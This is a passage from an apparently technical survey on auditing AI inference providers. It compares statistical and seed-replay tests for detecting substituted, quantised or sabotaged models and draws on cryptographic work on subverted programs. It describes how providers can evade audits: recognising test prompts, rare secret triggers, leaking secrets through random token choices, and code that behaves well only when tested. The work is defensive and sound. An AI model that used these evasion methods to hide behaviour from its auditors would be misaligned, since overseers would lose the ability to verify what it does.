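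The auditor first scores each response. At every position, the reference model ranks the whole vocabulary from the most to the least probable token. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in the response. A three-token response with ranks 1, 1 and 8 scores (0 + 0 + 2.08)/3, or about 0.69. A response full of unlikely tokens has a higher score. The researchers tried five scoring functions and chose this one because it best separated models from their altered versions.

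The auditor then compares the deployed response's score with the scores of, say, 100 reference responses to the same prompt. If the deployed score exceeds 74 of them, its percentile is 0.74. The auditor breaks ties at random. If the two systems are identical, the percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the percentiles from many prompts should be evenly spread.

A Cramér–von Mises test checks for that spread. The auditor sorts the n percentiles, subtracts each from its ideal evenly spaced value, sums the squared differences, and adds 1/(12n). With four prompts, the ideal values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the observed percentiles are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the statistic is about 0.38, below the roughly 0.46 needed for significance at the 5% level. All four percentiles are above 0.5, but four prompts are too few to rule out chance. If the same pattern continued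 over more prompts, the statistic would grow roughly in proportion to their number.

In the paper's experiments, the rank test had more power than the MMD test for the same number of API calls. The experiments covered quantised models, hidden system prompts that weaken safety training, further training, and replacing the model entirely. The advantage comes partly from extra access, because the rank test needs the reference model's token probabilities as well as its text to score a response.

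Some differences can still cancel out when the percentiles are pooled. Suppose an alteration confines the percentiles to the lower half of the range on half of the prompts, and to the upper half on the others. The pooled percentiles would then look evenly spread, and the system would pass the test. An auditor can reduce this risk by also testing separate groups of prompts, such as coding and medical questions, but must then correct for the additional tests.

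### Asking for very short answers

Another way to reduce the number of samples needed is to sort responses into a few categories. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that released the weights of the Kimi K2 model in 2025, did this in its K2 Vendor Verifier, which compares other companies' hosted versions of the model with Moonshot's own service. The verifier focuses on tool calls, which are commands the model outputs for outside software, such as a command to run a search. It checks whether the hosted model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's service does, and whether the calls follow the required format.

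Whether the model calls a tool is a yes-or-no outcome, so the sample sizes at the start of this section roughly indicate how many responses are needed to detect a change in how often it does so. An increase in malformed calls takes fewer responses to detect if the reference almost never produces them, because a handful is then strong evidence of a fault. When responses are sampled at random, even Moonshot's own service won't make the same decision on every run. A tester therefore has to compare a host's rate of agreement with the official service against the rate between two runs of the official service.

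Several tests published in 2026 restrict the possible answers by using prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and the most common answers differ between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Because so few answers are likely, an auditor can estimate the distribution from a small sample. The auditor needs only text from a trusted service, not weights or token probabilities.

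Bruckner measured 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The test used 40 prompts, ten questions in each of four languages, and most models answered each prompt 30 times. Collecting the answers cost $34.44. To measure reliability, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared the halves with each other and with those of other models. The equal error rate was 7.3%, measured at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects a genuine model as often as it wrongly accepts a different one. With only eight prompts and about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%.

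These error rates are for telling different models apart, not for detecting rounded weights or faulty sampling code, which may change the distribution much less. Answers also differed between providers even when they served the same model. Of 34 such pairs of providers, 10 were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that updated weights or permitted quantisation could explain such gaps.

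*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a formal test for relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. The auditor first asks five multiple-choice questions 1,000 times each through a trusted service and stores the answer counts. The auditor then asks the relay each question 50 times, for 250 queries in total. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts for each question, giving five p-values.

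Miao and colleagues combine the p-values from the five questions with the Cauchy combination test, which converts each p-value p into tan[π(0.5 − p)] and averages the results to get T. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, while a very small one becomes a very large number, so weak results from most questions don't hide a strong result from one. The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. If four questions give 0.5 and one gives 0.0001, T is about 637 and the combined p-value is about 0.0005, whereas averaging the p-values would give 0.4.

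Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 current models, running 1,000 audits of each. Even for the substitution that was hardest to detect, Tencent's Hy3 for GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four models in their cost analysis, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. These audits gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over honest and substituted services.

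They also changed only the settings or instructions, leaving the model the same. Telling DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, use lowercase or reply in JSON made it fail the test at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. Someone who only wants to know which model is running would count these failures as false alarms, but for an auditor of inference code, an unannounced system prompt is a real deviation if the specification rules it out.

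Short answers also leave much of the inference code untested. In Anthropic's routing error, a short question with a one-word reply would have reached the servers for million-token prompts only if the error misdirected it. A one-word reply also gives a fault fewer chances to corrupt a token than a reply of several hundred tokens does. These tests take little compute to check which model is running, but auditing the whole implementation also requires longer and more varied prompts.

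### Detecting a change that affects only some requests

A provider can make a change harder to detect with any of these tests by applying it to only a random fraction f of requests. In the yes-or-no example, altering 10% of requests shrinks the gap from 0.05 to 0.005 and raises the number of answers needed from each side from 1,560 to about 157,000. In general, the number of answers needed to detect a shift in an average grows as 1/f².

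*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test called IRIS that can sometimes do much better. It looks for individual responses that the reference model would almost never give. The auditor asks the reference and a set of possible substitutes for short random strings, such as coin flips or digits. A classifier learns to distinguish their answers using 179 features, including how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. A response counts as a "tell" if the classifier rates it as very unlikely to have come from the reference.

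Suppose half of the substitute's responses are ones the reference model would never give. If the provider sends 10% of requests to the substitute, 5% of all responses will reveal the substitution, and an auditor who sends 60 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the provider sends only 1%, the auditor needs 600 requests for the same chance. The number of requests needed now grows as 1/f, where f is the fraction sent to the substitute, so reducing f tenfold requires ten times as many requests instead of a hundred times as many.

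The auditor can use fewer requests only if tells are extremely rare among honest responses. Keeping the false positive rate to 5% over 60 requests requires that fewer than about 0.08% of honest responses be tells. An auditor would need about 3,600 reference responses without a single tell to be 95% confident of that. If the honest model gives tells more often, or the substitute gives few, the auditor has to compare two rates, and the number of requests needed moves back towards 1/f².

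The researchers simulated partial routing by mixing real responses from 17 commercial and open models. When 30% of requests went to a substitute model, an IRIS audit of 80 requests detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. The 85% average covers 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54, many of them pairs of closely related models, were too similar for IRIS to separate reliably. When the substitute was known, IRIS also estimated the fraction of rerouted requests to within about 4 percentage points.

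Miao and colleagues estimate the same fraction by finding the mixture of stored answer distributions that best fits a relay's answers. In simulations with an even mixture of two models, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200, consistent with error shrinking in proportion to the square root of the sample size. Both methods assume that the provider picks the requests at random and at a constant rate.

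In a direct comparison on six sizes of the Qwen3 model, IRIS ranked services with 20% rerouting above honest ones 90% of the time after 8 requests, compared with 57.5% for the rank-based test. Guessing would give 50%. But every request in this comparison used the same prompt for a random string, which suits IRIS and prevents the rank-based test from using many ordinary prompts, its main strength.

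IRIS is also designed to ignore some changes that matter to an auditor of inference code. Zhang and colleagues consider temperature changes outside the test's purpose because they don't save the provider money, and see IRIS's low rate of flagging them as a strength. Gao and colleagues found temperature changes easy to detect with the MMD test. IRIS alone is therefore not enough for an auditor who needs to check the sampling settings.

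### Providers who try to evade the test

Cai and colleagues are much more pessimistic about all such methods. They tested detection methods against quantised copies, random substitution and providers that recognise benchmark questions. In the version of their paper published at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and conclude that tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions.

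The quantisation results partly support this verdict. The MMD test had almost no power against 8-bit copies of two of the models, but it detected 4-bit copies of several Llama models every time. Detecting random substitution takes many samples when the substitute produces only a small fraction of the outputs and the models are similar, but few when the substitute gives answers that the reference almost never does. "Unreliable" is therefore a fair description for an auditor who must catch every substitution, but too strong for one who mainly wants to catch large changes.

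In the April 2025 version of their paper, Cai and colleagues considered log-probabilities stronger evidence than text, limited mainly by how few services provide them. In the later version, they conclude that methods that use log-probabilities fail in production because of ordinary variation between runs. An auditor who requires an exact match will therefore reject honest services.

A statistical test doesn't need an exact match. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2026) requests a single token of output at a time and compares average log-probabilities, since individual values vary between runs. Suppose the log-probability of some token varies between honest runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an alteration shifts its average by 0.02. Individual readings from the honest and altered code would overlap heavily, but about 100 readings from each would give 80% power, by the formula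 for the yes-or-no example with 0.05 as the standard deviation.

Averaging removes only the random part of the variation. If the provider's machines consistently round differently from the auditor's, taking more readings will make that harmless difference more statistically significant. The method is therefore best suited to monitoring one service over time, with earlier readings as the reference. An alert then means that something has changed since those readings, which could be harmless, such as new hardware. If the service was already altered when monitoring began, the comparison would not reveal it.

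Better statistics help less against benchmark evasion, because the provider controls which system the auditor samples. Asking one question hundreds of times makes an audit easy to recognise. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit, but left for future work an experiment on whether rewording preserves a model's answer pattern. Miao and colleagues leave relays that recognise audit requests as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the answers that such tests look for, so that it passes without any rerouting.

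Of the methods described here, the rank-based test best prevents the provider from recognizing the audit by the form of its prompts, because each prompt can look like a normal customer's request and appears only once. It doesn't help detect behavior triggered by an input that the auditor never sends.

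## Changes that pass every sampling test

Even if the best available test finds no difference between the deployed and reference outputs, an auditor must make three more assumptions to conclude that nobody has subverted the code: that a harmful change must alter the distribution of outputs, that the test prompts trigger the changed behaviour, and that the system treats the auditor like any other customer. A larger sample helps only with the second assumption.

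### Harm that leaves the distribution alone

A program that chooses at random among several acceptable outputs can leak a secret by using it to guide the choice. An attacker with the right key can read the secret from the outputs, but to everyone else the choices look random. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) notes that such attacks can cripple a cryptosystem even when its output is indistinguishable from that of a secure reference implementation.

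One example is the attack by Bellare and colleagues that biases an encryption program's random choices. Berndt and Liśkiewicz restate the limit on the watchdog's advantage for any number of random bits:

advantage ≤ q/2^(2^r) + advantage against the pseudorandom function

Here q is the number of ciphertexts the watchdog requests, and r is the number of random bits the honest program uses for each one. A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The last term measures how well an efficient tester can distinguish those outputs from truly random ones.

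The double exponent comes from a counting argument. With r random bits, the honest program has 2^r equally likely ciphertexts for a message. The attacker's keyed function labels each one 0 or 1, and the subverted program picks at random among those whose label matches the bit being leaked. Someone who doesn't know the labels has no reason to expect one ciphertext more than another, so the choice still looks uniform. This fails only when no ciphertext has the required label. With r = 2, there are four ciphertexts and 16 equally likely ways to label them, only one of which has no ciphertext with the required label. With r = 7, there are 128 ciphertexts, and the chance of failure is 1 in 2^128.

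For r = 7 and a billion queries, the first term is 10^9/2^128, or about 3 × 10^−30. The watchdog therefore learns practically nothing from a billion ciphertexts unless it can break the pseudorandom function. The attacker can recover a 128-bit key from 128 ciphertexts. The proof assumes that different random choices always give different ciphertexts and that the randomness is fresh each time. Bellare and colleagues warn that detection becomes possible if a system reset makes the program reuse old random bits.

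To apply this formula to text generation, an auditor can measure the program's freedom by its min-entropy, which is −log₂ p bits when the most likely output has probability p. The min-entropy is about 0.15 bits if the most likely reply has a probability of 0.9, and about 20 bits if that probability is one in a million. Counting the random bits the sampler uses doesn't work, because many different random numbers can select the same token. A sampler might draw a 32-bit random number for each token, but if one token has a probability of 0.99, nearly all of those numbers select it.

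Berndt and Liśkiewicz extend the result to every randomised algorithm with enough min-entropy, but they measure min-entropy by its lowest value over all inputs. A language model's output is almost fixed when the prompt asks it to repeat a word, so their theorem doesn't guarantee that someone could subvert a text generator undetectably on every prompt.

Undetectable watermarks have the same kind of definition, which *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) also uses. Many watermarks don't meet it, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists four well-known ones that are detectable. An undetectable watermark can be embedded only in text with enough randomness, as *SoK* explains. Black-box undetectable backdoors in a model's weights meet a similar definition, under which no efficient tester who can query both the original and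 the altered model can find even one input on which their outputs differ.

Some weaker guarantees cover only one reply at a time. Suppose a hidden key decides whether a service always answers "yes" or always answers "no" to a question that the reference answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. An auditor without the key learns nothing from one answer but can find evidence of the change by repeating the question, because an honest service would give ten identical answers only about once in 500 attempts. An auditor who sends each prompt only once, to avoid being recognized, cannot collect this evidence.

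These results concern leaks through choices that an honest program could also have made. Altered code that gives some users worse answers does change the distribution of their answers, and enough samples from their accounts would reveal it. The amount a program can leak is also limited. Berndt and Liśkiewicz note that a program with ten random bits per output can reliably hide at most ten bits in each output. They also prove that an attack designed to work on any encryption scheme, without knowledge of its internals, can hide in each ciphertext only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the key length. But even small leaks add up when a service answers millions of requests.

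### Prompts that never reach the change

More samples do help when the altered behaviour is visible but rare. Suppose it occurs on a fraction ε of the prompts from which the auditor draws at random. One prompt misses it with probability 1 − ε, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. To reduce that probability to 5%, the auditor needs

n × ln(1 − ε) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so n ≈ 3/ε. If the alteration affects one prompt in a million, the auditor needs about three million prompts.

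| Random test prompts | Chance of missing a change that affects 1 prompt in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | below 0.001% | 82% | 99.98% |
| 3,000 | below 0.001% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 5% |

This is the best case, because it assumes that the auditor recognises an altered reply on sight. Recognition can be much harder, as *API-TAIL* (2026) shows with a test for detecting providers that send some requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, about 20 replies come from the cheaper model, but the test still has to distinguish them from the varied outputs of honest providers. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. If a change affected only one prompt in a million, 200 requests would have a 0.02% chance of producing even one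 altered reply.

An *API-TAIL* audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and uses two to eight minutes of GPU time to score 200 replies. At those rates, three million replies would cost less than $2,400 in API charges and take 500 to 2,000 GPU-hours. A determined auditor could afford that, but an attacker can make the trigger much rarer with almost no effort. If the trigger is a secret random string of 128 bits, a billion guesses have a chance of about 3 × 10^−30 of hitting it. That is the same number as in the encryption example, but here it doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor who can only send prompts and has no clue to the trigger.

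A change this rare can still do great harm, because the attacker knows which inputs trigger it. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer that stores a scrambled version of the administrator's password, called a digest. At login, a hash function scrambles whatever the user types, and the computer compares the result with the stored digest. A subverted hash function could work normally except on inputs that start with a secret string, for which it returns the rest of the input unchanged. An attacker who has obtained the digest can then log in without the password by typing the secret string followed by the digest. Random tests would almost never reveal this fault, although the paper notes that a simple sampling test catches changes that affect a larger share of inputs.

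The paper also presents a way to repair such a function. After the attacker has supplied the code, someone publishes a list of random strings. The repaired function combines each input with these strings, runs the subverted code on the results and combines the answers. The attacker couldn't have known which inputs the code would receive, so a trigger planted earlier no longer works. Rewording a user's prompt at random might similarly remove a trigger that depends on exact wording, but it wouldn't remove one that depends on the topic. There is also no simple rule for combining the answers to several reworded prompts.

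The fraction ε also depends on the distribution from which the auditor draws prompts, which Cai and colleagues include in their definition of an audit. A change that affects questions about one local election might appear in one test prompt in a million but in a tenth of the questions that voters in that town ask. An auditor who suspects the right topic can find such a change with far fewer prompts, but guessing the topic is hard. Suppose a topic accounts for one prompt in 1,000, and the change affects one in 1,000 prompts on that topic. For a 95% chance of reaching the change, the auditor needs three million prompts when sampling from all topics, but only 3,000 when sampling from the right one.

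An audit report should therefore state the smallest ε the audit could probably have detected. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, which introduced the IRIS test, criticises earlier methods for fixing the number of queries in advance, because auditors then can't tell whether their budget is large enough to detect a given deviation. If a change affects one prompt in a million, an auditor who reports "no deviation in 10,000 prompts" had only a 1% chance of testing an affected prompt.

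### Code that behaves well only during the test

The formula for rare triggers assumes that a prompt has the same effect whoever sends it and whenever it arrives. If the code checks the date, the account or the network address, the altered fraction ε can be zero for the auditor and large for everyone else. In that case, the auditor will miss the change no matter how many prompts they send.

An offline watchdog can't guard against time bombs, so Bemmann and colleagues exclude them from their model by considering only programs that don't remember earlier runs. They also have to assume that a supposedly deterministic component really is deterministic. Otherwise, an attacker could make it deviate at random, just too rarely for the watchdog to detect with its limited number of tests.

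Regular testing can catch a time bomb after it has gone off. Bemmann and colleagues mention earlier work on hardware security devices that relies on a "semi-online" watchdog to do this. But repeated tests don't help if the service recognises the auditor every time.

An online monitor can catch an altered reply without anyone having to guess the trigger, but it may not check every exchange. Suppose it checks a random 1% of them and can recognise any altered reply in that sample. An attacker who uses the trigger once has a 99% chance of escaping notice, but after 300 uses that chance falls to 0.99^300, or about 5%. Detection therefore depends on how often someone uses a trigger, not on how many triggers are possible. A clean record suggests that nobody used a trigger often during that period, but a dormant one could still be in the code.

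The watchdog needs a sample that the provider can't control, because a provider that chooses which exchanges to hand over can leave out the incriminating ones. Even with such a sample, leaks hidden in a model's random choices are as hard to detect in real traffic as in a test, because randomly generated text usually has more than one acceptable version. Bemmann and colleagues describe a stronger "omniscient" watchdog that also sees the program's internal state, including its secret keys. In AI inference, the corresponding information would include the random numbers used to pick each token.

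### Leaving the program no choice

Cryptographers' most direct defence is to allow the program only one acceptable output. A program that can choose among 128 acceptable outputs can signal up to seven bits by its choice, since 2^7 = 128, but with only one it can't signal anything. Bellare and colleagues call the risk the "danger of choice" and recommend encryption schemes with unique ciphertexts, where at most one ciphertext decrypts to a given message for a given key and state.

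This requirement is stricter than requiring the encryption program to be deterministic. An honest deterministic program always produces the same ciphertext in the same situation, but the recipient's software might also accept others, and a subverted program could choose among them. With unique ciphertexts, any other output fails to decrypt properly. Bellare and colleagues prove that if every subverted ciphertext does decrypt properly, even an attacker who holds the secret key built into the subverted program can do no better than chance at telling its ciphertexts from honest ones, and so can't extract any hidden information from them. The program can use a counter that both sides track, so that sending the same message twice still produces different ciphertexts.

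A specification for AI inference can approximate this by fixing the seed, so that each prompt has one correct reply. Anyone who can compute that reply can then check the deployed model's reply directly, without estimating a distribution. *SoK* similarly observes that if a prompt calls for one fixed response, the response can't carry a watermark unless the model disobeys the prompt.

A program with unique outputs can still give a wrong answer on a secret trigger. The zero-advantage result assumes this does not happen, so someone still has to check the outputs in use. According to Bemmann and colleagues, defences based on unique ciphertexts need an omniscient watchdog, which holds the decryption key and can verify that the ciphertexts decrypt.

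*Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2017) points out that removing randomness also has drawbacks. Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can read it, can't meet its standard definition of security without randomness, because an eavesdropper could encrypt likely messages and see which result matches the intercepted one. Generating keys also requires randomness, so a fully deterministic scheme has to get its keys from a trusted source.

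Russell and colleagues instead keep the randomness but separate it from the rest of the program. One component generates random numbers. Another computes the output from the message and a random number, and each pair has only one correct output. The watchdog tests the components separately, and a small piece of trusted code connects them. The second component has to use the random number it receives, so it can no longer choose one that leaks a secret. If it uses a different number, comparing its output with the specification can expose the mismatch.

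The random number generator could still discard numbers until it produces one that suits the attacker. Testing its outputs may not reveal this, because the bias can be detectable only with the attacker's key. Russell and colleagues therefore use two generators, isolated from each other, and combine their outputs with a hash function. Neither generator has access to the combined number before supplying its part, so neither can discard numbers based on the combined result. Their proof covers the case in which both generators contain the same backdoor.

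An AI inference program splits naturally between the source of random numbers and the code that computes the logits and selects a token. The auditor would need access to both parts. Bemmann and colleagues call it hopeless to eliminate hidden channels from a subverted randomised program that users can access only as a black box. An auditor who receives sampled text without the random numbers used to generate it has only black-box access.

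Splitting the program makes the trusted part smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Russell and colleagues still rely on the hardware, the basic functions of the operating system and the code that connects the components. They also need real isolation between the components, and suggest using virtual machines or protected areas of a processor. Their security proof treats the specified hash function as perfectly random. Bellare and colleagues add that even clean source code can be subverted when it is compiled or run.

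Testing components separately also assumes that they behave the same way once connected. That assumption failed without any attacker on Anthropic's TPU servers in 2025, when a compiler fault made the token-selection code work or fail depending on which unrelated operations ran around it. An auditor who has approved every component must still trust that the production servers run those same components, connected in the specified way.

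## Replaying a response with a shared random seed

Fixing the seed almost fully determines what an honest service would return, so an auditor with a copy of the model can compute the expected token at each position and compare it with the one the service returned.

Karvonen and colleagues designed their main method, Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), to tolerate the rounding differences between machines that run the model correctly. The method scores how far each returned token is from the one the reference would have produced.

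### Scoring one token

Token-DiFR relies on the random numbers that most engines add to the logits before picking the token with the largest total. The software makes each number by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u), which produces Gumbel noise. Each token then has the largest total with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so picking the largest total is equivalent to sampling from the model. This procedure is called the Gumbel-Max trick.

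Suppose three tokens have logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces the noise values 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.1, so the auditor expects the second token. The score, which Karvonen and colleagues call the post-Gumbel margin, is the expected token's total minus the returned token's total. The margin is 0 if the service returns the second token, 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 if it returns the first, and 2.4 − (−0.1) = 2.5 if it returns the third.

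An auditor without the seed would consider the first token the most ordinary answer, since the three tokens have probabilities of about 56%, 34% and 9%. With the seed, the auditor would count it as a mild mismatch, because an honest machine would return it only if rounding had shifted the top two totals by 0.3 relative to each other. Returning the third token would take a shift of 2.5, which rounding is much less likely to cause.

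At other temperatures, the auditor multiplies the noise by the temperature and leaves the logits unchanged. This picks the same token as dividing the logits by the temperature would, and it keeps margins from different temperatures on the same scale.

### Scoring a whole response

A service has to generate text one token at a time. The auditor already has the full response, so it can feed the prompt and response to the reference in a single forward pass that gives the logits for every position. Karvonen and colleagues put this at three to five times the speed of generation.

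The single pass also keeps one mismatch from spoiling the rest of the comparison, because the reference predicts each token from the text the service produced before it. Suppose the service continues "The capital of France is" with "the" where the reference would have produced "Paris". The reference then predicts the next token from "The capital of France is the", and the comparison continues. If the reference generated its own answer, the two texts would have little in common after the mismatch.

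If the reference's top-k or top-p filter excludes the returned token, that token has no total and its margin is infinite. This happens even in honest runs, for about 4 in 10,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, because rounding can push a token across the edge of a filter. A single infinite margin would make the average infinite, so the auditor clips every margin at a maximum. With a maximum of 5, margins of 0, 0, 0.3 and infinity average 1.325.

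The auditor then averages the clipped margins over a batch of hundreds or thousands of tokens and flags the service if the average is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor generates responses with the specified implementation on trusted hardware, replays them in the same way, and sees how high the averages go. If the specification allows several kinds of hardware, the calibration runs can include all of them.

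### How many tokens the auditor needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with nine configurations of each. The reference ran on Nvidia H200 chips with the vLLM inference engine, at temperature 1. Four configurations were legitimate variations. Three of these used different chips or split the model across four chips, and the other used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. The remaining four configurations each had one fault: weights rounded to 4 bits, an 8-bit cache, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed. (The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them.) Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens.

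In most of the honest configurations, at least 98% of tokens matched the reference exactly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share ranged from about 95% with Hugging Face's software to 99.9% when the auditor copied the provider's set-up. But even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token has nearly all the probability and is picked with almost any seed. The evidence comes from the minority of positions where more than one token had a real chance of being picked, so the auditor needs many tokens.

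The researchers measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a batch from a faulty configuration scores higher than an honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, measured with a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%.

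| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's abstract reports an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but this is the ordinary AUC, which includes thresholds that would flag many honest providers. An auditor who can accept only 1% false positives needs closer to 1,000 tokens. That is still far fewer than the 12,500 tokens the MMD test used in simulations by Gao and colleagues, where it still missed most 4-bit copies of one model.

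For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 were typically enough to detect the 8-bit cache. Mixing different chips and software in the honest baseline barely changed these results.

The choice of baseline made a large difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the auditor used the same chips and software as the provider, they could detect even the temperature change from a few thousand tokens. When the baseline pooled several vLLM set-ups, they could not distinguish that change from honest variation at all using the average margin. Adding the honest Hugging Face runs made the 8-bit cache hard to detect as well, because their margins were about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main results because they thought such a large difference shouldn't count as noise.

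The temperature change is hard to detect because the seed still supplies the same noise, which the service multiplies by 1.1. In the three-token example, the top two totals become 2.11 and 2.49, and the second token is still chosen. The choice changes only when the totals are nearly tied, so the margins are small, much as they are when rounding changes the choice.

### Faults that affect one token in a hundred

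The researchers also simulated a bug in the sampler. For a random 1% of tokens, the sampler chose with equal probability among either the 2 or the 32 most likely tokens. This bug resembles the fault on Anthropic's TPU servers in 2025.

Token-DiFR detected both versions of the bug in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the pooled baseline, the average margin failed to detect the top-2 version. A rare fault produces a few very large margins, and both clipping and averaging reduce their influence. When the researchers set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero and averaged what was left, they detected the top-2 version perfectly with 10,000 tokens at a 1% false positive rate.

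A milder clip therefore suits rare bugs, and a harsher one suits faults that shift many tokens slightly, such as rounded weights. Choosing the right clip could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. An auditor doesn't know which fault to expect, but once the forward pass is done, computing averages with several different clips takes almost no extra compute. Each additional average adds another chance of a false alarm, so the auditor has to calibrate them together.

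### Why matching an average isn't enough

Without the seed, the auditor could still use cross-entropy to measure how unlikely the returned tokens are under the reference. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the reference gives each returned token. In the three-token example, the values of −ln p are 0.57, 1.07 and 2.37. The first token is wrong for this seed, yet it gets a lower, and so better, score than the correct second token.

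A dishonest provider can exploit this by lowering the temperature. Rounding the weights slightly raises the text's average cross-entropy under the reference model, and a lower temperature brings it back down. Karvonen and colleagues took a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and a version with an 8-bit cache, and adjusted the temperature of each until its average cross-entropy matched the reference's. The accuracy of detectors based on cross-entropy fell nearly to chance, while Token-DiFR kept its accuracy. With the 4-bit version's temperature lowered to 0.89, about 93% of its tokens matched the reference, the same as before the adjustment.

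Cross-entropy detected the temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B that the average margin missed, because a higher temperature makes the text more surprising overall. For faults such as quantisation, it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR, but it works when the provider won't share seeds. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running both cross-entropy and Token-DiFR.

### Checking a service at temperature zero

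An auditor can avoid the seed by requesting temperature zero, where the right token is the one with the highest logit. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores fell between those of the unaltered model and the version with an 8-bit cache, close to what the company advertised. SiliconFlow's scores were near those of an 8-bit model, which it openly offered. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap.

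Checking outputs at temperature zero is a good way to find mistakes but a weak defence against sabotage, because a provider can run the honest code for requests that specify temperature zero and different code for all others. The setting is also not always available. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a study of how to trace failures in AI agents, notes that current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

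### Fingerprints of the forward pass

If the provider shares some of the model's activations, the auditor can check the forward pass with far fewer tokens. Activations differ slightly whenever the calculation does, but the returned token can stay the same, so the auditor learns little from a matching token.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less than small ones. Storing each value with its position would take about six bytes, so the method finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients at two bytes each. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes. An auditor reruns the model over the text, finds the largest values again and checks whether they are close enough to those encoded in the fingerprint.

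In tests on three models, TOPLOC caught every substituted model and every altered prompt, including one that told the model to always praise tacos. It caught every run that used 16-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit and never rejected an honest run, even across different chips. The gap between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was much smaller, and Ong and colleagues doubt the method could reliably detect it across different set-ups.

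Activation-DiFR, the companion to Token-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection. The provider and auditor use a shared random seed to build the same projection matrix, which reduces thousands of activations to a handful of numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so sets of activations that are far apart usually stay far apart after compression. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens gave an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights, and 16 tokens gave 0.998 for the 8-bit cache even under the strict 1% limit. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

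Neither method checks the sampling. In the Activation-DiFR experiments, detection of a wrong seed or a wrong temperature stayed close to chance at a 1% false positive rate. Ong and colleagues point out that a provider could therefore generate the answer with a small model and run the large one only to produce the fingerprints.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a provider would save nothing, because it still has to run the correct model. That seems too optimistic, since running a model over finished text is several times faster than generating with it. The argument also applies only to a provider trying to save money. Someone who wants to plant a message or give certain users bad advice would willingly run the extra pass.

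### How much hidden information gets through

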